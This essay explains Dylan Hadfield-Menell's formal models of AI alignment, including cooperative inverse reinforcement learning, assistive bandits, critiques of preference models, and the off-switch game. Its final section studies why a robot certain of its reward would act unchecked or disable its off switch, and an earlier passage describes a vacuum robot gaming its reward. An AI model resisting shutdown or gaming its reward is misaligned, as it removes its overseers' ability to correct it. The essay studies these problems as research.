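# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's framing of AI alignment as academic computer science

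## Why Hadfield-Menell sought a version of alignment that computer science could study (2013–2015)

AI alignment, or "value alignment" in early papers, is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell took it up in the mid-2010s as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now an associate professor at MIT. He writes on his MIT home page that AI should respect the values of society as a whole as well as those of a system's users. In 2016 he and his advisers Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel published a paper that models alignment as a cooperative game between a person, who knows the goal, and a robot, which has to learn it.

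Two years earlier, Hadfield-Menell worried that a very capable machine with a badly stated goal might pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Researchers call the extreme case "existential risk", meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This worry was hard to turn into a computer science conference paper. Reviewers want a definition, then a theorem about the thing defined or an experiment on it, and there was no agreed definition of an aligned system.

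### From robot arms to alignment

Hadfield-Menell started his PhD in robotics. He worked on combining the planning that chooses a robot's actions, such as picking up a cup and then putting a plate in the dishwasher, with the planning that finds arm movements to carry them out without hitting anything. Then Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, came back from a sabbatical talking about value alignment. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), an interview with Lucas Perry, Hadfield-Menell places this towards the end of his first year. He was in his fifth year at the time of the interview, which puts Russell's return at about 2014. That date fits other accounts of Russell's movements. O'Reilly's *Stuart Russell* lists him as holding a chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014, and Pocketmags' *AI and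 Uncertainty* describes a winter evening in 2014 when he was listening to music on the Metro, on his way to a choir rehearsal, and decided that AI should support human moments like that one.

Hadfield-Menell has given different accounts of how quickly he followed Russell. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he says Russell came home and proposed a complete change of direction. In Imbue's *The value alignment problem in AI* (2021), he says he and Russell talked for about a year before he committed. He also describes a year's gap in the 2018 interview, so 2015 is the likelier date for his decision.

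In 2021, Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, that AI researchers in 2015 knew very little about safety concerns and that the subject was something of a taboo. He thought many of the people he and Russell argued with wanted to protect their funding from another "AI winter", the collapse that followed when the field failed to live up to the hype of the 1980s. Slow progress during the winters had also made fears about AI seem far-fetched, according to the article *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*.

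Documents from 2015 partly support his account. On 30 June the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, held a debate on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, lists the panelists as Russell, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) presented policymakers with a choice between worrying and dismissing the idea as hyperbole. By December Atkinson had written of "Luddite-induced paranoia", and Russell and Tegmark (2015) had replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*.

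But Russell and Tegmark open that reply by pointing to major growth in funding and research on safe AI during 2015, and Veloso held a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds such work. So the subject was probably more "taboo" in conversations among AI researchers than in the world around them, and even among researchers the taboo was weakening. Hadfield-Menell was also describing the motives of people he disagreed with.

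### The models he had to work with

A student of robot planning already had a language for goals, built on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

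Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his dissertation, uses a coffee-making robot as a running example, and it will do here with some made-up numbers. The robot finds the coffee machine dirty. A cup brewed now is worth 4; a cup from a clean machine is worth 10; either way the job ends with the cup. Rinsing earns nothing, takes one step and works four times in five. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value V of standing in front of a dirty machine is the better of the two options:

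V = max{ 4, 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V) }

If the robot keeps rinsing until the machine is clean, V comes to about 8.8. That beats 4, so it rinses.

Now suppose the owner is late for work and a quick cup is really worth 9 to her. Brewing at once gives 9 and rinsing first gives 8.82, so the robot should brew at once. It cannot discover this through more planning. Experience can teach it that rinsing works less often than its model predicts, but not that the quick cup should have been valued at 9 instead of 4. Hadfield-Menell makes the general point in his dissertation that, with enough data, a system can learn how the world behaves, but it cannot learn the goal unless someone adds an assumption connecting goals to behaviour.

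A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers the case where the robot cannot see the whole state. Suppose the robot can't look inside the machine and thinks it is equally likely to be dirty or clean. A warning light comes on 90% of the time when the machine is dirty and 20% of the time when it is clean. If the light is on, the probability that the machine is dirty rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The robot then chooses its action based on this probability distribution, which researchers call its belief state. This is much harder to compute than the solution to an MDP, which algorithms can find in polynomial time. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that exact solutions are feasible only for small ones.

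Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse of planning. It uses someone's behaviour to infer the reward function they appear to be pursuing. In the version the dissertation builds on, a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. Suppose a robot starts out thinking its owner is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, her favourite is worth 1 and the other 0, and β is 2. A coffee-lover then picks coffee 88% of the time. After seeing her choose coffee once, the robot is 88% confident that she prefers it, and after seeing her choose it twice, it is 98% confident. If β were 0, she would choose at random and the robot would learn nothing about her preference.

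Hadfield-Menell likes to use a morning routine to show the problem with a robot that infers a person's rewards from watching her and then maximises them as its own. The robot will wash its own face and try to drink the coffee, when she wanted the coffee to be ready for her.

### The designer outside the model

The 4 and the 10 in the coffee example came from whoever programmed the robot. In Hadfield-Menell's view, AI researchers had left this person out of their mathematics. In the 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, he said that the field's theory starts from an "exogenously defined objective", one that comes from outside the model. He thought this had been a fine way to make progress but had also "put blinders on the field", and he called misspecified objectives, at least in some ways, "a bug in the theory".

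In practice, someone who wants a robot to vacuum a room writes down an objective, picks an optimisation algorithm, watches what happens, then changes the objective or the algorithm and tries again. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield-Menell gave the classic example of a robot rewarded for sucking up as much dirt as possible, whose best policy is to dump the dirt back on the clean floor so that there is more to suck up. In a lab, somebody notices and fixes the reward. Such fixes are part of the know-how that, as he said in the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, graduate students pass on to one another and leave out of their papers. Researchers then give the name "AI" to what he described to Imbue as "the machine part of that loop".

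Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that when he worked on motion planning, it was his job to make sure the simulations and robots did what he actually meant. Nobody needed to study that job formally, he said, because in a lab you can break some hardware and start again. Outside the lab, the details often have to be right the first time. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he complained that designers have to foresee what their incentives will do, and that many engineers have got it wrong.

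Russell shared this diagnosis. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he calls the fixed-objective approach "the standard model" and argues that it will become untenable in real applications because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. Hadfield-Menell reached the diagnosis partly through economics. In his last undergraduate year, he had taken a course on incentives that covered the principal–agent problem, or how one party gets another to act on its behalf when their interests differ. He applied the idea to AI, treating the designer as the principal and the system as the agent.

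He may not have been able to put much of this into words in 2015. He told Imbue that when he started he "definitely did not have access to the sentences I just said", and that finding the terminology was a big part of the research.

### How he chose problems

The same caution applies to Hadfield-Menell's descriptions of his method, which he gave in interviews between 2018 and 2021, well after he had begun using it. When Perry summarized how theorists arrive at their models, Hadfield-Menell called the summary "a pretty good description of a pretty fuzzy process". Still, the interviews are surprisingly consistent.

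Hadfield-Menell started by replacing the real problem with one he could work on. Human preferences change, and people may not have preferences in any precise sense. In 2019 he called them ultimately a fiction of some kind, though a useful one, and he had no answer to the philosophical questions this raises. So the 2016 paper assumes that the person has one fixed set of preferences. He acknowledged that this model is not an accurate picture of the world, but defended the assumption as a way to "identify a related problem to the one that we're really faced with", one that allows technical progress and might yield insights that transfer to the real problem.

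Hadfield-Menell changed the accepted mathematics as little as he could. He described the Markov decision process as a sort of coordinating theory for AI research, and told AXRP that the aim in 2016 was to extend it "in the minimal way" that would allow for two players, one of whom does not know the objective. In his dissertation, he likewise promised "simple extensions to standard formulations". Small changes are scientifically useful because if a model differs from a familiar one in a single respect and the best behaviour changes, the researcher knows what caused the change.

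Hadfield-Menell describes the resulting models as an "analytical tool". When Daniel Filan asked him on AXRP what listeners worried about existential risk should not expect, he was emphatic that building a system today as the solution to one of these games would not meaningfully reduce that risk. The system would have to keep track of its uncertainty about what people want, he said, and current methods of statistical inference are too weak to do this in any system powerful enough to be dangerous. The models can show which designs are likely to fail and which research deserves investment, such as methods for estimating uncertainty about what people value. They provide targets without "a recipe for how to implement those targets". In 2018 he had sounded somewhat more ambitious, describing the search for a setup that does the right thing in theory and might work with real people if someone could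 implement it, but he added that most of these approaches were very far from practical.

Finally, he wants the problem to be worth solving for people who don't share the worry about powerful AI. He said in 2019 that thinking about powerful AI is valuable "even if you don't think that that's what's going to happen", because it is basic research into the science of artificial intelligence. His favourite example is recommender systems. Engineers at YouTube or Facebook can measure clicks but can't easily measure regret, so they already face the problem of a badly stated goal. In his view, people concerned with existential risk did themselves a disservice by neglecting this connection, since a theory of machines that nobody can overrule also helps with machines that are merely hard to oversee. In 2018 he similarly advised students to get into AI research generally, build a strong mathematical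 background, find an adviser who would teach them to submit papers, and learn what the AI research community was going to find interesting. He told them the connections to safety would be there later.

Hadfield-Menell also uses this method to decide what not to work on. In the 2019 interview, Perry urged him to consider "amplifying wisdom", or using present-day AI to help people make better moral decisions before the technology outruns them. Hadfield-Menell did not disagree in principle, but said he did not know how he would do research on it. He then tried to frame it as a research problem, in which one process might identify the features of the world that a person cares about and another might work out the trade-offs between them. But he pointed out that this was already how he thought about value alignment, with "wisdom" substituted for "values". He asked Perry for a positive description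 of a wise process. Perry offered the example of a man who lights a fire to keep warm and burns down his village. Hadfield-Menell replied that the man had failed to account for some of his own values, and Perry conceded that he had no worked-out theory.

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had spent a great deal of time on what "value-aligned" means for a system that makes mistakes. He tests people's intuitions with a chess program. If he tells them that 90% of its suggestions are bad, most say it isn't aligned with the user. If he instead starts by saying that the same program searches for exactly the right goal, the user's winning, and always finds a win within ten steps but is otherwise short of computing power, they almost always call it aligned but stupid. He said he could write down plenty of mathematical properties for such a system but did not know which of them deserved the name "partial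 value alignment".

The drawback of this test is that important questions can fail it, and Hadfield-Menell seems aware of that. He remarked in the same conversation that computer science selects for people who like boxed-off problems they know how to solve, and he wanted more people from the humanities in the field. He also called understanding how societies come to label things right and wrong a critical research programme, though he had no formal version of it to offer.

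### What could not pass peer review

In 2021, Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the 2016 model makes it possible to study the limits on how well people can communicate their goals. When Filan said he hadn't got that from the paper, Hadfield-Menell agreed that it probably wasn't in there. He said it was part of the motivation and not something "you could get through peer review in 2015".

Hadfield-Menell's idea was that a designer who specifies a system is in effect choosing its response to every situation it could ever meet. He reasoned that because nobody can think through all of those situations, people can supply only a limited amount of information about what they value. He thought that a gut feeling about this limit drives much of the concern about existential risk, but his remark was not an admission that the mathematics was a respectable cover for a concern about extinction. He named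 no rejected paper or hostile reviewer, and he was speaking six years after the event.

The claim that Hadfield-Menell set out to build legitimacy for alignment is largely an interpretation, though it has some support. He said that a later paper, on whether a machine would let people switch it off, was partly meant to convince sceptical AI researchers of a point, and that it "and things like it" had "arguably" made the subject less of a taboo. His advice to students shows that he thought about what the community would find interesting. But in the interviews he described a way of finding problems he could make progress on, and he did not talk like someone carrying out a campaign. In 2019 he admitted to "incredible difficulty" in conveying what the 2016 paper was for, and said that he had only recently come to understand its value himself.

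## The 2016 paper: alignment as a game between a person and a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes about half a page to define the game that Hadfield-Menell had such trouble explaining. A parameter that the robot can't see, θ (theta), encodes the person's goal and determines the reward that both of them receive. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) the simplest case of an "assistance game", a broader name for games of this kind.

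### What the game adds to a Markov decision process

| Part | MDP | CIRL game |
|---|---|---|
| States | One set | One set, visible to both players |
| Actions | One set | One set for the person, another for the robot |
| Transitions | Depend on the state and the action | Depend on the state and both actions |
| Reward | A given function | A function of the state, both actions and θ; both players receive it |
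| Reward parameters | None | A set Θ of possible values of θ; only the person sees the true one |
| Starting distribution | Over states | Over pairs of a state and a θ; both players know it |
| Discount factor | Yes | Yes |

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ. Both players know the probabilities for this draw (the "prior"), but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. The world then moves to a new state, while θ stays the same. The robot's policy can use everything it has seen the person do, but not the rewards, which it doesn't see. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

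In the coffee example, θ would determine whether a quick cup is worth 4 or 9 to the owner. The robot has only a probability for each value, and it has a reason to find out more because its payoff is the owner's actual reward.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL) identifies two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first is that the robot can end up wanting the coffee for itself, which CIRL fixes by having the robot and the person share the person's reward. The second is that IRL assumes the person does her task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. Brewing a cup efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to brew coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out the spare supplies, and a good pupil would ask what the steam button does and might make a bad cup on the first try. CIRL needs no extra rule telling the person to teach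 or the robot to learn. The person teaches because a better-informed robot will get her more reward later.

An earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the "hidden-goal" MDP of 2014, also has an assistant help someone whose goal it can't see. The main difference is that their model treats the person as part of the environment. Her behaviour is evidence about her goal, but she doesn't change it to account for the assistant. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, she is a player in the game and can adapt her behaviour to the assistant.

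### Why the game is easier to solve than it looks

Games in which cooperating players have private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. The general version, the decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. In CIRL, however, the person's only private information is θ, which stays the same throughout the game.

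The paper's first theorem uses this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule covering every possible θ, such as "if you prefer coffee, go left; if you prefer tea, go right". The person follows the rule, and the coordinator updates the odds on θ from what she does. The POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, so 100 world states and 10 values of θ make 1,000. An optimal robot therefore only needs to keep track of the current state and its belief about θ. The belief is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that once the robot has updated it, the details of the person's past actions no longer matter.

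Computing the answer is still hard. POMDPs are already difficult to solve, and here the coordinator has to choose among rules instead of single actions. If the person has 5 actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly 10 million, to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor. Because the person in a CIRL game has full information, a solver can work out her best action for each θ separately. The method also relaxes the assumption that she is perfectly rational. In the larger games that could now be solved, the simulated person taught the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

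The other two theorems are about apprenticeship, where the person and the robot first take turns acting and the robot then works alone. Once alone, the robot gets no more evidence, so its best policy is to act as if θ were equal to its average value under the robot's belief. The last theorem shows that when a robot expects expert demonstrations, the best way to teach it in some games is to depart from expert behavior.

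### Paperclips and staples

An example about office supplies proves the last theorem. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes either two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes either 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. An "expert" in the paper's sense takes the best action on her own turn and ignores what the robot will learn from it, so she makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples would be worth 67.5, so the robot makes them. They are worth only 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have taken θ to be 0.5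 and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

Counting both turns, she is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips, as Hadfield-Menell puts it in his dissertation. The first two are equally good when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

By symmetry, 51 of each and 92 paperclips are equally good when θ is 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make one of each whenever θ is between these thresholds, whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. If she makes two staples, the robot can now infer that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still its best reply. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's.

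The gain is small, though. Averaged over all values of θ, an expert and her robot earn 69, and teaching adds about 0.27. A single counterexample is enough to prove the theorem, but finding out whether teaching ever matters much takes an experiment.

### The navigation experiment

The experiment used a robot moving around a grid. Each cell's reward came from a few smooth bumps, or "features", at locations both players knew, and θ set the height of each bump, positive or negative. The person steered for the first half of the time, and the robot steered alone for the second half. The robot inferred θ with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that assumes better routes are exponentially more likely.

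Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstrator chose a path that scored well on

(reward along the path) − η × (squared difference between the features this path visits and those the robot would expect from someone with her θ).

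The number η sets how much reward she gives up in order to communicate. In the paper's illustration, her path visits both of the high-reward areas. The researchers drew 500 random reward parameters for each condition, with either 3 or 10 features, and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. Lower numbers are better:

| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
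|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret (reward lost because the robot doesn't know θ) | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence (mismatch between inferred and true behaviour) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared error in the estimate of θ | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 10 features, teaching removed almost three quarters of the regret but barely improved the estimate of θ. The robot apparently learned enough to go to good places without learning much about the person's values in general, which would matter if someone moved it to a different map.

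Teaching also worked best when the robot assumed that the person made a moderate number of mistakes. If it assumed that she moved at random, it could learn nothing from her path. If it assumed that she was nearly perfect, it expected the same path for many values of θ and could not tell them apart.

Both demonstrators were programs, not people, and the instructive one knew which algorithm the robot was running. The result shows how much a well-informed teacher could gain, but not whether real people would teach this way.

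*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was a nine-page paper in the 2016 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A reviewer could judge its definition and theorems, its comparison with a baseline that other researchers used, and its robotics task with measurable errors without having any opinion about superintelligence. The paper also drew connections to optimal teaching and the economics of principals and agents. It showed that many existing IRL algorithms are best responses to one particular kind of person, which gave researchers working on those algorithms a reason to care. The introduction opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine, but it spends half a sentence on AI's long-term future and the other half on making usable systems.

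### What θ could be

The model assumes one person with a fixed θ that she knows, a prior that both players share, and perfect coordination between them. Games with several people came later. The 2016 model needs θ to be both fixed and easy for her to act on, but neither of the two readings of θ that Hadfield-Menell gave on AXRP meets both requirements. If θ stands for something like a person's welfare in the philosophers' sense, it is plausibly fixed, but its connection to her behaviour could be "incredibly complicated", and it is doubtful that she knows it. If θ stands for how she feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behaviour are more reasonable, but it is wrong to treat θ as fixed.

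He also acknowledged that much of the work on assistance games lacked a rigorous way of choosing priors, and said the problem was probably worth a couple of PhD theses. For a product with many users, a company could estimate the prior from data. For a worst-case analysis, he would allow as wide a range of reward functions as possible. Daniel Filan, the host, pointed out that a learner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two but not from one that leaves out the truth altogether. Hadfield-Menell agreed. By then he was thinking a lot about that failure, which he called "missing features".

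### A person who is still learning what she likes

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relaxed one of these assumptions in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). Someone from a society without tea or coffee may pick tea the first time and regret it, and a robot that treats that choice as her preference will keep serving her the wrong drink. The paper models her as playing a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. In each round she asks for an arm and the robot decides which one to pull. She then sees the payout, while the robot sees only her requests.

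If she already knows the best arm and asks for it more often than any other, the robot can help by pulling whichever arm she has requested most. The total expected loss then stays finite however long they play. The same strategy can fail forever if she is still learning which arm is best. Suppose coffee always gives her a reward of 0.5, while tea gives her 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. She tries tea once, gets a bad cup and switches to coffee. The robot then settles on coffee too, so she never gets another cup of tea and neither of them learns that tea is better on average.

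The robot can solve this by serving every option now and then, less and less often, and otherwise giving her what she asks for most. Trying every option helps her learn what she likes, which has to happen before the robot can learn it from her. If she usually asks for whatever has been best so far, the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

A better learner isn't necessarily easier to help. A person who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same arm again after a payout and for a random different one after a failure. Alone, she does badly because she abandons good arms after a single failure. But the robot can infer from each request exactly what the last payout was, so it can play as well as if it had seen the payouts itself. In simulations with 4 arms and 50 rounds, this strategy lost 3.5 on average with a robot's help, close to the 3.2 lost by the best strategy without help.

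The simulations also measured how much reward is lost when the robot wrongly assumes that she already knows what she wants. One simulated learner picked the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot that modelled her correctly raised her total reward by 2.13, and one that took her for an expert lowered it by 3.95. Four of the five kinds of learner did worse with a robot that took them for experts than with no robot. The learners were again programs, and Chan and colleagues list the lack of realistic human strategies as a significant limitation. Their model also keeps θ fixed, so it covers a person who discovers her preferences but not one whose preferences change.

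### Rich codes are brittle

Coordination is the one assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give up in the 2016 paper itself. The paper's optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they agreed on everything before the person saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players this way. Asked on AXRP how to use such equilibria, Hadfield-Menell answered, "Carefully." He values them mostly as limits. If even the best possible pair leaves the robot ignorant of something the person cares about, no design can solve that problem without more interaction. He did think people sometimes move towards a best response, for example when they avoid clicking on something because they know the recommender system will show them more of it.

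Agreement on what the person's actions mean matters more as communication gets more efficient. In another example from the same interview, a robot watches a person in a maze before acting in a similar one. She can solve the maze as well as she can. The robot learns a limited amount this way, but the method only relies on people roughly doing what they want, and her chance of making a mistake will tend to depend on how bad it would be for her. If nothing in the practice maze matters to her, she can instead treat left and right as 0 and 1 and spell out her reward function in as much detail as she likes. If the robot reads the moves with a different code, there is no limit to how badly it can do. He said this turns the problem into "a preference specification specification problem".

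The bandit example shows this. Suppose the person asks for arm 1 after every payout and arm 0 after every failure, whatever she thinks of those arms. A robot that knows this code can play optimally, but one that reads the two symbols the wrong way round will look for the arm that pays least. Less extreme mismatches also reduce the person's reward. In the simulations, when the person played win-stay, lose-shift, a robot trained for that strategy raised her reward by 3.75, while one trained for a more sophisticated learner lowered it by 2.21.

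*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a "literal" person, who just pursues her goal, with a "pedagogic" one, who chooses her actions to teach a robot that takes them literally. It proves that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does better than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so switching to a pedagogic robot can only hurt. Replacing the literal person with a pedagogic one can only help, because the pedagogic person has optimised her actions for a literal robot. A designer who can't tell whether people are teaching is therefore safer assuming that they aren't, though this gives up some of the efficiency that CIRL was meant to capture.

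Two papers from July 2026 reduce the need for advance agreement or make it easier to reach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a person can reveal her goal in a single step by choosing between actions that are equally good for the task. A robot using standard inference learns nothing from such a choice, but one that expects to be taught can interpret it as a signal. They test the idea on a simple block-building task and still describe exact solutions to assistance games in general as intractable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let the two players each learn a near-optimal policy over time, without a central coordinator. This learning replaces the advance agreement, but the person must follow a learning algorithm too.

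### Whether preferences are the right target

Other critics doubt that θ exists at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count CIRL among the approaches that reduce human values to preferences and preferences to one number. They object that people sometimes can't rank two options, which is different from finding them equally good. In the office supplies example, if the person can't choose between 90 staples and 50 of each, CIRL has to treat the two options as worth the same to her, which makes θ 4/9. But then 91 staples would have to be better than 50 of each. If one more staple leaves her just as undecided, no value of θ describes her. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If he is right, the utility function the robot is trying to estimate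 doesn't exist.

Hadfield-Menell's best reply is probably one he gave to the Future of Life Institute in 2019, when he described θ as an encoding of what you would like the system to do. On that reading, CIRL doesn't depend on a theory of human psychology, but it still requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that requirement in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one thing for another, but object to it for an assistant that helps someone across her whole life.

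They also regard the *Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* as only a partial fix. It handles a person who finds out what she wanted all along, but not someone whose values really change or who has adapted her preferences to an oppressive or addictive environment, because her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this critique and argues that current methods for training language models still treat preferences as uniform and static.

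Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align an AI system with the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They first ask that a good assistant not presume to be certain about what a person prefers, citing the CIRL paper. Their proposal keeps the robot's uncertainty but drops the single number it was uncertain about, and it is much harder to prove theorems about.

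Even if θ exists, behaviour alone can't reveal it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah, another of Russell's students, gives the example of picking an apple over an orange. He may like apples, or he may like oranges and be systematically terrible at getting what he wants. Both explanations fit every choice he makes, so the robot needs some assumption about how people make mistakes. Shah noted that people infer one another's goals all the time, so workable assumptions probably exist, but his own attempt to learn people's biases along with their rewards had left him somewhat pessimistic. He was firmly against inferring a utility function once and optimising it forever, but more open to a system that stays uncertain about the reward and keeps checking with people.

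## Shutdown, obedience and faulty reward functions as small formal models (2016–2020)

A robot that keeps checking with people, as Shah would prefer, is safe only if it stops when they tell it to. Russell argued that almost any task gives a robot a reason to stay switched on, even without a survival instinct, because you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He was answering the many AI researchers who expected no trouble with shutdown. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps their most common response. Some added that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody had programmed it to want to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned Russell's argument into a single-round game.

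### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by announcing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human is rational, so she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. The robot's options are worth:

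- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the best option because she blocks the bad action and allows the good one. Compared with acting, it avoids the expected loss from bad actions (4 here). Compared with switching off, it gains the expected benefit of good ones (6). Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors point out that the same reasoning underlies the theorem that free information never has negative value.

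Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting and deferring to a perfectly rational human are then both worth 10. If the human makes even occasional mistakes, deferring is worth less, so the robot acts without consulting her. A robot that treats its reward function as certainly correct is in this position, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it places no value on its own survival.

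The inspiration was a 2015 paper by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and colleagues on "corrigibility", a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They tried to modify an agent's utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could get was an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

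The two models differ in what the robot can learn from the human's use of the off switch. In the earlier one, her choice carries no information about utility, so it is like a random event to the robot. If a coin toss decided whether the robot in the example could go ahead, deferring would be worth 1, half as much as acting. In the off-switch game, she presses the switch because the action is bad, so the robot can gain by leaving the switch alone.

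### A human who makes mistakes

If the human decides wrongly with probability e, she sometimes blocks good actions and allows bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Unequal stakes change this. If the unlikely bad outcome costs 100 instead of 10, the 95% robot defers until e reaches about 0.34.

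Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution. They found that the gain from deferring is

(variance of U) × (how strongly her decision responds to U) − |mean of U| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

Their example of the second term outweighing the first is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task that the toddler can't judge, so giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

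Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both assumptions. Their robot needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The human's two kinds of mistake affect the value of asking differently. In the 60% example, a nervous owner who never allows a bad action can block up to two thirds of the good ones and still be worth asking, whereas the robot gains nothing by asking an owner who approves everything.

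Hadfield-Menell has given conflicting answers about whether a designer who can't measure e should guess high or low. In 2018 he told the Future of Life Institute that it was maybe better to underestimate how rational people are, and said that the off-switch paper had looked at the consequences of both errors. On AXRP in 2021 he first gave the same answer, reversed it after Filan observed that a robot defers less to a more error-prone human, and then said the matter was not easy to work out. The paper doesn't settle the question, because it varies the robot's uncertainty about U but not its estimate of human rationality.

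The worked example suggests that whether the robot should lean towards trusting the human depends on how confident it already is. At 60% confidence, ignoring a perfect human lowers its expected payoff by 4, while deferring to one who decides at random lowers it by 1, so the robot should lean towards trusting her. At 95% confidence, the losses are 0.5 and 4.5, so it should lean the other way, provided that the 95% is justified. If a robot that is still learning overrates the human's rationality, it also reads too much into each of her choices and becomes confident too soon.

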